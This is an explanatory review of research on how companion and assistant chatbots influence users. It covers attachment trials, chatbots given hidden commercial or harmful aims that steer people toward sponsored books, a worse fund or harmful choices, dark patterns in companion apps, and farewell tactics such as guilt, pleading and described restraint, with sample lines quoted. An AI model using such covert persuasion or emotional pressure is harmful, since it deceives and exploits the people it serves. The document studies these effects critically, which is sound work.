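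People didn't find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, so a higher opinion of the advice probably doesn't explain the increase. Affection for the chatbot might explain it, but so might sycophancy. A chatbot that tends to agree with users will more often recommend what they already meant to do, and they can then truthfully report that they followed its advice.

The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the AI's manner did. People who discussed emotional subjects scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who debated policy. Some gap was inevitable, since a policy debate gives a person little to act on. But the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, which suggests that people who regularly take their problems to a chatbot come to rely on it more.

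Giving the AI a memory of past conversations had surprisingly little effect. Participants noticed the difference, rating the AI's memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it didn't. But memory didn't change how likeable or engaging they found the AI, and it moved them only 3 points towards seeing it as a friend. Among the versions without a memory, participants thought the relationship-seeking ones remembered more than the cold ones. This is evidence against the idea that people bond with a companion mainly because it remembers them, although a companion that someone has confided in for years would have far more information about them than this model had. Participants also felt fairly comfortable sharing personal thoughts with whichever version they had, averaging 68 out of 100, so a company may not need an affectionate chatbot to collect users' personal thoughts.

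### A change of belief that one session did not produce

At the end of the month, participants answered questions about whether AI is actually conscious, has emotions, is self-aware, and experiences pleasure and pain. Most still thought it isn't conscious, but those who had talked to a relationship-seeking version scored 4.9 points higher. Among people who had only one session, the difference was 0.9 points and not significant.

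Most of the other results concern how people felt about the chatbot, but this one is a measured change in what they believed about AI in general, not just the model they had talked to. That belief could make later pressure more effective, because someone who thinks a companion can suffer has a reason to give in when it begs them not to leave. Some users already campaign on behalf of AI.

It is less clear that the bond caused the change. A relationship-seeking model talks as if it had feelings and experiences, and participants may have come to believe some of what they heard over the month. The results by dose fit this explanation. Attachment peaked at the moderate dose, but the researchers report that belief in an AI inner life rose in a straight line with dose, as one would expect if people were responding to the model's claims and not to their own affection. The study could have missed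 a modest peak in that belief, though.

The comparison with a single session may also have missed changes in belief that lasted only a few days, because those participants answered the questions a month after their only conversation.

### The persuasion tasks

Kirk and colleagues also had the AI try to influence people. In the policy debates, the model argued for one side of each issue, and participants rated their support before and after. Every week they discussed a moral dilemma, whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether they would carry on with the study. The researchers have kept the results of these tests for a separate paper. The published findings show that relationship-seeking AI increases attachment, but not whether attached people comply with more of its requests.

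The donation task is the most promising because it involves real money. If people with the moderate dose gave more than others in the fourth week but not in the first, the growing bond would be a plausible reason. If donations were highest at λ = 1, where attachment was weaker, they would need another explanation. Even a clear effect on donations wouldn't show that people would grant a request that served only the AI's owner. The discussion about staying in the study most resembles a companion's plea to a departing user.

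In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen raises the possibility that an AI could use its rapport with someone to persuade them more effectively. The talk covers research at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that worked on the trial. Gausen also describes the trial as showing "self reinforcement loops of attachment and separation distress", but the trial supports only part of this. Relationship-seeking versions of the AI did increase people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship later, though the link between a person's distress and that intention is a correlation.

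### Following advice from an unfamiliar chatbot

People follow a lot of AI advice even without a lasting bond. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group.

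The figure for hobbies shows how easily people say yes to this question. Nobody checked what participants had done, and some may have wanted to seem cooperative. Still, if around three-quarters of people say they follow advice from a chatbot they have talked to for 20 minutes, the fact that companion users follow their companion's advice is almost no evidence of attachment.

The researchers found no significant link between whether people followed the advice and its stakes, which software rated by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was. Even among participants who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. But participants chose their own problems, so this is only a correlation, and the advice was mostly sensible. The researchers judged 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful, and a filter had replaced those before participants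 saw them.

Luettgau and colleagues didn't vary how friendly the chatbot was, but they did measure sycophancy. Overall, it had no detectable relationship with following advice. In a later exploratory analysis that divided sycophancy into parts, people whose conversations contained more flattery or validation-seeking were more likely to follow the advice. However, people who draw flattery out of a chatbot may also take advice readily.

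Giving the model personal information had a small effect. In a randomized comparison, 77.7% of participants said they followed its advice when it had their demographic details and questionnaire answers, compared with 73.6% when it did not. The researchers suggest that the information made the advice fit people's situations better. If so, a companion that knows its user well could be more influential simply because its advice is more practical.

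A chatbot's influence can also last without a stronger bond. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot that posed as a neutral, empathetic ethics coach. It had hidden instructions to push people's ratings of how immoral an event was in a particular direction within about five minutes. The changes lasted at least two weeks, although people found this chatbot no more likable than a control chatbot. Ordinary persuasion in each conversation could therefore explain a shift in a companion user's moral views over a month.

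### Repeated contact and personalised models

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether personalisation makes people feel closer to an AI and rely on it more. For 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a model. One group used a model that remembered earlier sessions, another used one given a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, and a third used one with no personal information. Repeated contact changed how close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalisation did. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and how receptive they were to advice.

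The finding about closeness is consistent with the weak effects of memory in the four-week trial. But all three groups had the same five days of contact, so the evidence for an effect of repetition comes from comparing earlier days with later ones. People may also answer the same questions differently by the fifth day. The model was also less emotional than it might have been, because the researchers rewrote its instructions after it escalated the emotional content of conversations in a pilot.

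Akbulut and colleagues' trial included a task that comes closer to measuring compliance than a survey does. After the last session, participants had to propose new uses for a household item, and an AI suggested some that were impossible. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers, so they had a financial reason to reject bad suggestions. The researchers used this task to compare personalised models with the ordinary one. Giving it to a separate group on the first day would also have shown whether five days of contact made people less critical.

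People who already have a companion may quickly warm to another chatbot. The 110 companion users in *How AI Companionship Develops* began to see a generic chatbot much as they saw their own companions after talking to it only about three times. How they saw their own companion also strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot. A user's apparent bond with one character may therefore come partly from how that user relates to any chatbot.

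This could weaken a company's power over its users, because in Emerson's theory, people who can easily find a substitute are less dependent. It could also help a scammer whose chatbot is new to the user. But everyone in the study already had a companion, so it can't show whether other people would warm to the chatbot as quickly.

*Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of persuasive conversations between AI and 770 Italian adults, who took part in four waves and reported after each session how far the AI had persuaded them. Researchers could use it to check whether people who came to trust the AI were easier to persuade in the next session. Such a link would not show whether trust made people easier to persuade or whether agreeing with the AI made them trust it.

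Evidence over longer periods comes from surveys, not randomised trials. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less interaction with other people and, through that, lower well-being. If companions do draw users away from others, those users have fewer people to question a companion's suggestions. But the survey can't rule out that people used their companion more because their social life was already shrinking. The researchers adjusted for dropout, but 63% of the original users didn't return. Of those who did, 108, or about a quarter, no longer used chatbots.

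## Experiments in which a chatbot has a hidden commercial aim

None of the trials lasting weeks used a chatbot with a commercial aim. In three shorter experiments, researchers gave a chatbot an aim that could conflict with the user's interests, such as promoting a particular product. The participants had no bond with the chatbot, so the results show how far an ordinary assistant can influence people's choices, without any additional effect from a bond.

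### Choosing a book from a partly sponsored catalogue

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a Kindle book that they expected to receive. The catalogue held 5,495 real titles, priced at about $3 to $10. Software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average, and someone unaffected by the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time. The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all five gave similar results.

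| Condition | How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Put them first in the search results, without a label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | Showed them first, but described every book neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | Tried to talk people into choosing them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | Did the same, after a warning and with a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
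| Covert persuasion | Tried to persuade people without letting them notice | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference. The large effect came from telling the chatbot to persuade.

The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the named books that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. The 9.5% score for covert persuasion is therefore lower than the share of that group who reported some bias, which was 14.6%, compared with 22.3% in the persuasive group.

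The chatbot often promoted sponsored books by making the others sound worse. In the persuasive condition, it attached caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. It seldom made plainly false claims. People chose sponsored books more often in conversations where the chatbot criticized the alternatives more or did more to connect the sponsored book with the reader's tastes. But the experiment didn't set which tactics the models used, so readers who were easy to persuade may have prompted more of them.

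The chatbot's success rate was about 20 percentage points lower when it hid its attempt to persuade, largely because it used these tactics less. A companion's success rate might fall less, since users expect it to know their tastes and would have less reason to find a personal recommendation suspicious. Nobody in this experiment had a history with the chatbot that would lead them to expect this.

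The label and warning lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, though the true reduction could be as large as 12 points. The labelled and covert groups took part two weeks after the other three, so the comparison assumes that similar people signed up both times. More than half of the people who received the warning still chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the label told people which books had sponsors but did not show them that the chatbot's descriptions were slanted, which is a problem for laws that rely on labels.

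After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbot produced real conviction. But most people in every group gave up a book worth about $7 for a dollar, so few can have wanted their choice very much. (The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the books and paid out the price instead, but nobody knew that while choosing.)

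When participants learned which books were sponsored and could decide again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. In the search condition, the share fell by only 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The persuasion knowledge model predicts this pattern, though most participants who had first kept their book kept it again.

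### Promoting the worse of two funds

Choosing a sponsored book isn't necessarily a mistake, since it may suit the reader as well as any other. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) used a task with a right answer. Participants decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, and then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. The units converted into real money at the end.

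Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units and took 3%. If someone invests *x* units each time, the final value is the market's growth multiplied by (*x* − 2) × 0.91 in Fund A, or by (*x* − 6) × 0.97 in Fund B. The growth is the same in both, so which fund pays more depends only on the amount invested. Fund A is better for investments of up to 66 units and Fund B for anything larger. For an investment of 100 units, the multipliers are 89.18 for Fund A and 91.18 for Fund B.

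The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, which identified the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally. In the experiment, they instructed it to promote one fund, chosen at random. They presented it to some investors as a neutral adviser and to others as their bank's adviser. Investors in the bank group were told that another participant, who played the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. This disclosed a conflict of interest, but not the size of the bonus or which fund would trigger it. Another group chatted with human advisers, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting.

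Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the percentage who did so with each adviser.

| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot reduced good choices by 29.3 percentage points when it promoted the worse fund. Telling investors about the bank's interest made almost no difference, although the experiment could have missed a protective effect of up to about 9 points. Both chatbots were more persuasive than the untrained humans. The comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 investors talked to a professional, and the difference from the chatbots was not significant when the advice favoured the worse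 fund.

Being able to solve the problem alone gave investors limited protection against bad advice. Among those for whom Fund B was better, 88% chose it without advice, but only 48% chose it when either chatbot promoted Fund A.

With average market growth, choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than 9 pence, so there was little reason to check the chatbot's arithmetic. People choosing a pension might check more carefully, but they would also face more complicated fees.

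Rapport can't explain much of this result, because investors most often sent just one message. GPT-5 mini, which wasn't told which advisers were human, later rated the transcripts for persuasiveness and gave the chatbots an average of 6.2 out of 9 and the humans 4.7. This difference statistically accounted for much of the chatbots' advantage. A model's rating is a rough measure, but the finding agrees with the political experiments in which arguments mattered more than friendliness.

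### Hidden goals in purchases and personal problems

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared decisions about purchases with decisions about emotional problems, which are closer to what people discuss with companions. The 233 participants each played a user who, for example, wanted a fitness tracker or had a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product with a low initial price but a subscription that would eventually exceed the user's budget. The harmful responses to emotional problems included avoidance and self-blame.

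Participants rated the options, had a conversation of at least ten turns with GPT-4o, and rated them again. One version tried to help the participant. A second, manipulative version had a scoring system that awarded it 100 points for steering the participant to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third version had the same scoring system and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. All three had access to the participant's answers to a short personality test.

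With the manipulative version, people switched to a harmful option in about 61% of financial cases and 42% of emotional ones. With the helpful version, they did so in 13% of emotional cases. The paper's figure for financial cases with the helpful version is 28.3% in the results but 35.8% in the abstract. Adding the list of tactics didn't increase harmful switches in either kind of case, so a company wouldn't need expertise in manipulation to get this effect.

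Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are easier to influence in financial decisions than in emotional ones. But even with the helpful version of the chatbot, people switched to harmful choices more often in financial cases. Compared with that version, the hidden aim raised harmful switches by roughly 27 to 33 percentage points in financial cases, depending on which figures are right, and by about 30 points in emotional cases. The hidden aim therefore seems to have been about equally harmful in both.

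Participants were less likely to suspect the manipulative versions in emotional cases than in financial ones. The researchers didn't ask about ulterior motives, but 8% to 10% of participants mentioned signs of them in emotional cases, compared with 13% to 29% in financial cases. In emotional cases, the version with the list relied mostly on making people feel good, which it did in 46% of its replies, and used guilt in 5%.

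The decisions were imaginary, and each of the six groups had only about 40 people. The researchers also excluded people with mental or physical health conditions to avoid distressing them, which may have removed some of the people most likely to depend on a companion.

### What the experiments leave out

All three experiments vary the chatbot's aim, not the user's attachment to it, so they show what a trusted adviser could do without an emotional bond. A bond would not necessarily make the adviser more persuasive. In the flood-barrier experiment, a warm tone on its own made the chatbot less persuasive.

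Emotional attachment may also have little room to increase a chatbot's influence when someone is choosing among similar products. If an unfamiliar chatbot can get 61% of people to pick a sponsored book, attachment could raise that figure by at most 39 points. Attachment could matter more by bringing the user back every evening for another recommendation, or by making it easier to sell things there are few good reasons to buy, such as a virtual gift for the companion itself.

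### One-sided bonds with AI influencers

Research on AI influencers, computer-generated characters that promote products on social media, measures something like a bond. Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers* describes a study by Zheran Liu, Juan Mundel and Patricia Huddleston. Participants knew the influencer was artificial, but those who felt a stronger one-sided connection with her were more willing to buy the products she promoted. The study measured immediate reactions to an endorsement, so the connection may have been closer to liking than to a lasting bond. In a survey about virtual influencers, *An Empirical Investigation of Parasocial Relationship Theory* also found that a one-sided relationship predicted the intention to buy. The strength of that relationship was linked to how much the influencer seemed to reveal about themselves.

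These correlations don't show whether the bond causes the purchase. Someone who already likes a brand may warm to the character who advertises it, which would produce the same correlation. People who enjoy influencers in general may both feel closer to them and shop more. Some people also give favourable answers to almost every survey question, which makes any two favourable attitudes look related. People can also say they intend to buy something without ever buying it.

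Researchers could avoid most of these problems by randomly varying how much an influencer reveals and then letting participants buy the product with their own money. Even then, the result might not apply to companion apps, which answer each user personally.

### How companion apps sell to their users

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five popular companion apps: Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. In late 2025, they went through each app as a new user, then bought virtual currency and a subscription. They recorded 276 instances of dark patterns, which are designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, intentionally or not. The annotators disagreed about 23 of them, often over whether ordinary marketing had become manipulative.

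Many of these practices are familiar from mobile games. All five apps have a virtual currency, which makes it harder to see how much real money something costs and can leave users with a small balance that tempts them to return. HiWaifu plays an unskippable full-screen video advertisement every time someone opens a chat. Linky gives users their daily rewards on the page that sells subscriptions.

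Other practices depend on the user's relationship with the companion. Replika, Linky and Paradot give each relationship a level that rises with certain actions, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". The researchers received a message that Paradot was creating memories, but when they clicked to see them, they got a prompt to upgrade. Replika displays the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion acts pleased when the user buys it something. A user who declines an upgrade may therefore feel that they are refusing a friend.

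Locked messages can have a similar effect. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of 16 young adults who had dated an AI, describes a woman whose companion would angrily block her during arguments. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, after which she had to pay to continue. The company earned money from these arguments, so it had little financial reason to stop them. But her account doesn't show that the company designed them to sell messages, and a language model trained on romantic fiction might produce such arguments without being designed to.

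Spending by attached users doesn't by itself show that they are being exploited. Another participant in the same study thought $40 was worth it because his companion helped with his mental health and, unlike his family, seemed to understand his autism. The companion gave that impression partly by inventing an autistic childhood of its own, so it is debatable whether he got good value or paid for a deception. He presumably knew that software has no childhood but still valued the conversations.

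Official records contain more allegations than findings. In January 2025, TJLP, a legal campaign group, and two other organisations asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the company behind Replika (TJLP, 2025). They accused Luka of misleading advertising, including invented testimonials, and of designing the app to make users emotionally dependent, which they said put users at risk of harms including financial harm.

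What users confide in a chatbot can also be sold. Character.AI's parent company was in bankruptcy proceedings by October 2026, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Forty attorneys general called for protections in any sale of the business or its assets, which include users' private conversations about their mental health and relationships. A buyer that users had never heard of could acquire years of these conversations.

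### Purchases by people who are already attached

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people already attached to a companion are more likely to buy what it recommends. The audit of the five apps recorded sales practices without measuring their effects, and the interviews had no comparison group. The closest test, the donation task from the four-week British trial, is still unpublished and involves a charity rather than a product.

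The book-choice experiment would be fairly easy to adapt for companion users. They could choose a book with help from either their own companion or an unfamiliar chatbot that knew as much about them. In both groups, the researchers could randomly decide whether to tell the chatbot to promote sponsored titles. If this instruction had a larger effect on people helped by their own companion, that would be evidence that the bond makes a sales pitch more effective.

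Such a study would have to be large. Salvi and colleagues recruited about 400 people per group to detect a 10-percentage-point difference between two groups. To detect whether the instruction worked 10 points better for a companion than for a stranger, researchers would need about 800 people in each of four groups, or 3,200 companion users in all. Few universities could easily recruit that many, but a large companion company could run a similar comparison on its own customers and keep the results private.

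## Farewell messages: what companion apps say when users try to leave

Whether a chatbot can keep someone talking is easier to study than whether it can sell them something, because researchers can time how long people stay. De Freitas and colleagues did this in the working paper that introduced Jessie, the chatbot that begged participants not to leave. The paper combines an analysis of how users say goodbye, an audit of six apps, and three experiments with about 3,500 American adults in total.

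### Saying goodbye to software

Although users can simply close an app, and most do, they said goodbye in 11.5% to 23% of conversations from three chatbots, depending on the data set. They said goodbye much more often after long conversations, and over half the time on some apps, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, compares companions to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy whose digital creature died if its owner neglected it. Children and adults knew it wasn't alive but looked after it anyway. People may say goodbye to a chatbot out of a similar habit, treating it with the manners they use with each other without believing that the software cares.

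A goodbye is also commercially useful, because it comes while the app still has time to reply. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that users who say goodbye are voluntarily signaling that they are about to leave, and that a company that earns money from engagement will be tempted to act on that signal.

### The audit of six apps

The researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion about a casual topic, then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now." They ran 200 of these conversations on each app and recorded the companion's reply to each goodbye. To stop an app's memory of one conversation from affecting the next, they made new Replika profiles and opened fresh conversations on the other apps. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they picked popular characters at random.

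Two of the researchers then sorted the replies into six tactics. The table shows how many of the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish used each tactic. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages. They add up to more than the total number of manipulative replies because some replies used two tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Replies out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 128 |
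| Implying that leaving hurts the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 79 |
| Pressing the user to answer a question | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 74 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "By the way I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 58 |
| Describing physical restraint | Grabbing the user by the arm and refusing to let go | 50 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on with the previous topic | 12 |

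PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, the wellness chatbot, used none. The paper's main figure of 37.4% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%. An early version of the abstract gave 43%, so accounts based on that version overstate the result.

The two researchers agreed almost perfectly about which replies belonged in which category. Their agreement shows that the categories are clear, but not that every reply in them is manipulative. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" out of politeness, and asking where someone is going is ordinary small talk. Excluding the replies that used only those two tactics leaves between 17% and 20% of replies, which is still a lot for conversations in which the "user" had sent only four messages before saying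 goodbye.

A more important limitation is that the audit covered only replies to goodbyes, so it can't show how often the same characters plead, tease or ask pushy questions mid-conversation. Some of the replies, such as "You're leaving already?", make sense only at a goodbye. But a character that is always dramatic would also be dramatic when the user leaves, even if no one had designed it to react that way to goodbyes.

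The audit shows how these apps treat new users, not long-term ones, because four exchanges are too few for a companion to adapt to someone. The researchers reached Chai through a programming interface instead of the app, which may also have affected its low rate.

### Jessie and the one more thing

The first experiment tested whether such replies keep people talking. The 1,161 participants chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, which ran on GPT-4 and imitated the style of companion apps. The researchers then told them to send one of three goodbyes of their choice. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell, "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day", or a line based on one of five tactics from the audit. The experiment did not test the tactic of ignoring the goodbye. A prominent button to end the conversation then appeared, and participants could leave at once or stay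 for up to ten more minutes. They earned a small bonus for each extra minute, but didn't know this until afterwards.

| Jessie's reply | Messages sent after the goodbye | Seconds spent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Curiosity hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
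| Pressure: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
| Guilt: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |

All five tactics increased all three measures significantly. The curiosity hook was clearly the most effective, and the guilt line had the smallest effect.

The paper's claim that these tactics raise engagement "up to 14x" comes from the rise in messages from 0.23 to 3.60. The ratio is large mainly because almost nobody wrote anything after a neutral farewell. The hook added about three messages of five words each and kept people for less than a minute and a half longer. The time people stayed also varied widely within each group, which suggests that many left almost immediately while a minority stayed for several minutes.

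Some of the hook's effect may have little to do with manipulation. A chatbot normally waits for a reply before it writes again, so anyone who wanted to hear the "one more thing" had to send at least one message. The neutral farewell gave people nothing to answer. A better comparison would have been a friendly question without pressure, such as asking what the person was doing that evening. If that had kept people just as long, the experiment would mostly have shown that people reply when spoken to. But the hook drew more than three messages on average, so the need to send one reply can't explain all of its effect.

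The participants also hadn't decided to leave; they were told when to say goodbye and which words to choose from. Someone about to miss a train would presumably be harder to delay. But the participants had finished their paid work and, as far as they knew, would earn nothing more by staying.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the conversation, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable, in this case a feeling.

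Curiosity helped explain why people stayed longer, sent more messages and wrote more words after the hook. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after every tactic, but not the extra time, which fits people who stop to tell the chatbot off and then leave. Reactance theory predicts such anger, but here it briefly produced more conversation, which is what a company would want. Guilt and enjoyment didn't explain any of the effects. After Jessie's plea, the analysis linked curiosity to less engagement, perhaps because the neediness made people less interested in what Jessie would say next.

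These results are less solid than the finding that people stayed. The researchers randomly assigned Jessie's reply but not the participants' feelings, which participants rated only after the conversation ended. Someone who had spent five minutes arguing with Jessie might remember being angrier at the start than they were.

Participants' replies suggest that some also stayed out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which the participant had sent at least one message after Jessie's reply. About 43% of these people answered politely, 31% were curious and 15% reacted negatively, with some overlap. Everyone who stayed after the curiosity hook showed curiosity, typically by asking what Jessie wanted to say. After the guilt line, 54% were polite and only 2% were curious. When Jessie asked "Don't I matter to you at all?", one person replied, "You have been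 more than enough." Another, whom Jessie had just "grabbed" by the arm, offered to come back after 8 p.m.

Politeness could therefore be one of the main reasons people stayed, but the questionnaire didn't measure it. Its questions about guilt covered remorse and wanting to apologise for leaving, and a person can be polite to a chatbot without feeling either.

A third of those who answered the restraint line reacted negatively, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?" A participant who received the guilt line wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

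Across all the tactics, 75% of the people who kept writing repeated that they were leaving, so much of what the researchers count as engagement is people saying goodbye again. An app that shows advertisements may still profit from the delay, but delaying people is a much weaker influence than persuading them to change their plans.

### Ten more minutes of conversation

The second experiment tested whether these replies work better after a longer conversation, as they should if their effect depends on a relationship. In it, 1,160 people talked to Jessie for either 5 or 15 minutes and then received either the curiosity hook or a neutral farewell. The hook again kept people much longer, but the length of the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to its effect on time, messages or words.

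The estimate is fairly precise. If people's times varied about as much as in the first experiment, the extra ten minutes of conversation could have raised or lowered the hook's effect by up to about 19 seconds. The hook added about 82 seconds in that experiment.

This experiment also gave better evidence about curiosity and enjoyment. Participants who received the hook rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with 50 to 52 after the neutral farewell. Enjoyment ratings were nearly the same in both groups, at 56 to 58. Because participants were randomly assigned to the two farewells, the hook must have caused the difference in curiosity. People stayed longer without expecting to enjoy themselves more, which is a reason to call the tactic manipulative even though the line is mild.

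De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that since the tactics work on the general population after only five minutes, "No one should feel like they're immune to this." That warning is reasonable for the curiosity hook, at least as a statement about averages. But if five minutes are enough, the experiments show that social pressure from software can delay people from leaving, not that affection for the software makes that pressure more effective.

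The second experiment also tested the tactic that should depend least on a bond with the companion, since anyone might want to hear the end of an unfinished sentence. A plea such as "I need you" should matter more to someone who cares about the speaker. De Freitas and colleagues expected guilt to do little in a single short conversation, because people usually feel it towards those they are close to. They accept that guilt might work better in longer or more intimate relationships. It might also work worse, if users get used to a companion that objects every night. Neither experiment tested these possibilities. Diaries and chat logs come closer to capturing relationships that have lasted for months.

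A direct test would randomly assign either a guilt-inducing message or a neutral farewell to people saying goodbye to a companion they had used for a day, a month or a year. If the guilt-inducing message extended long-term users' conversations more than newcomers', that would suggest that attachment makes it more effective, although long-term users also differ from newcomers in other ways.

### What the tactics cost the company

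In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an invented app called Companiona. The user said "I'm going to head off now", and the chatbot replied with one of the five manipulative lines or with "Okay. That's all for now". Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. They also rated how liable the company should be for the message and whether it deserved to be sued.

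| Chatbot's reply | Intention to quit | Intention to criticise the app | Company's liability | Deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 46 | 35 | 58 | 17 |
| Curiosity hook | 43 | 36 | 64 | 17 |
| Leaving too soon | 48 | 39 | 66* | 16 |
| Pressure to answer | 60* | 52* | 61 | 20 |
| Guilt | 70* | 62* | 76* | 31* |
| Restraint | 74* | 67* | 76* | 37* |

*Significantly higher than for the neutral reply.

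The coercive and needy lines would be bad for business if people acted on these intentions. The curiosity hook had no significant negative effect on any measure, although it was by far the best at keeping people in the conversation. A company that cared only about engagement would therefore do best to keep using the curiosity hook and remove the lines that rely on guilt.

Comparing the hook with the neutral reply may make the hook look more harmless than it is. The neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now", is rather curt, and people reported a fairly high intention to quit that version of the app. The kinder farewell from the first experiment might have led to a lower intention to quit. People can also easily say they would leave an invented app. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year would lose much more by leaving, and might put up with messages that a stranger finds repellent.

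After the first experiment, a participant posted an unprompted screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit, and other participants joined in. They called the chatbot clingy and possessive, and one said it was like an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left her.

De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at noticing manipulation when a chatbot uses the curiosity hook. His own results are more mixed. Participants in the third experiment rated all five lines, including the hook, as more manipulative than the neutral reply. But they were reading someone else's conversation and answering questions about manipulation, while people in the middle of a chat may not think about it.

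Curiosity does less to keep people talking when they perceive an intention to manipulate them, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026). This announcement of a talk De Freitas gave in August 2026 summarises what appears to be a newer version of the research. The persuasion knowledge model would predict this finding, which suggests that teaching users to recognise the tactic could weaken its effect.

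Companies may gain less from manipulative replies than the headline figures suggest. Suppose the effects in the first experiment carried over unchanged to real apps. Of every 1,000 conversations, 115 to 230 would include a goodbye, and 43 to 86 of those would get a manipulative reply. With the audit's mix of tactics, each such reply would add about 40 seconds, for a total of between half an hour and an hour of extra use, or 2 to 3.5 seconds per conversation. The gain would be larger on apps where users say goodbye more often or if guilt works better on people who are attached, and larger still if delayed users drift into another long conversation.

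### Whether anyone designed the lines

The audit shows that the apps produce these replies but not why. De Freitas and colleagues list several possible causes, including the developers' instructions to the model and the way they train it, and leave open whether designers know how common the replies are. De Freitas has also said that companies may not always realise what their chatbots are doing, according to msg global's *Manipulative Tactics of AI Chatbots*. (One of his co-authors works for msg global, a software company.)

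Replika has disputed the impression that its companion discourages users from leaving. A spokesperson told *WIRED* in 2025 that it is designed to let users log off easily and even encourages them to take breaks. Both claims could be true of many conversations, since 138 of Replika's 200 replies in the audit (69%) contained no manipulation, but the other 62 did, despite the stated design goal.

The wording of some replies suggests that they draw on fiction. One describes grabbing someone by the arm and puts the action between asterisks, as people do in online role-play. A language model trained on romantic stories and users' own role-play could write this without being instructed to keep people online. Users also write many of the characters on apps such as Character.AI. If someone creates a jealous boyfriend who becomes popular, the character will probably object when people leave. The researchers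 chose at random from popular characters, so their figures for three of the apps partly reflect what users like.

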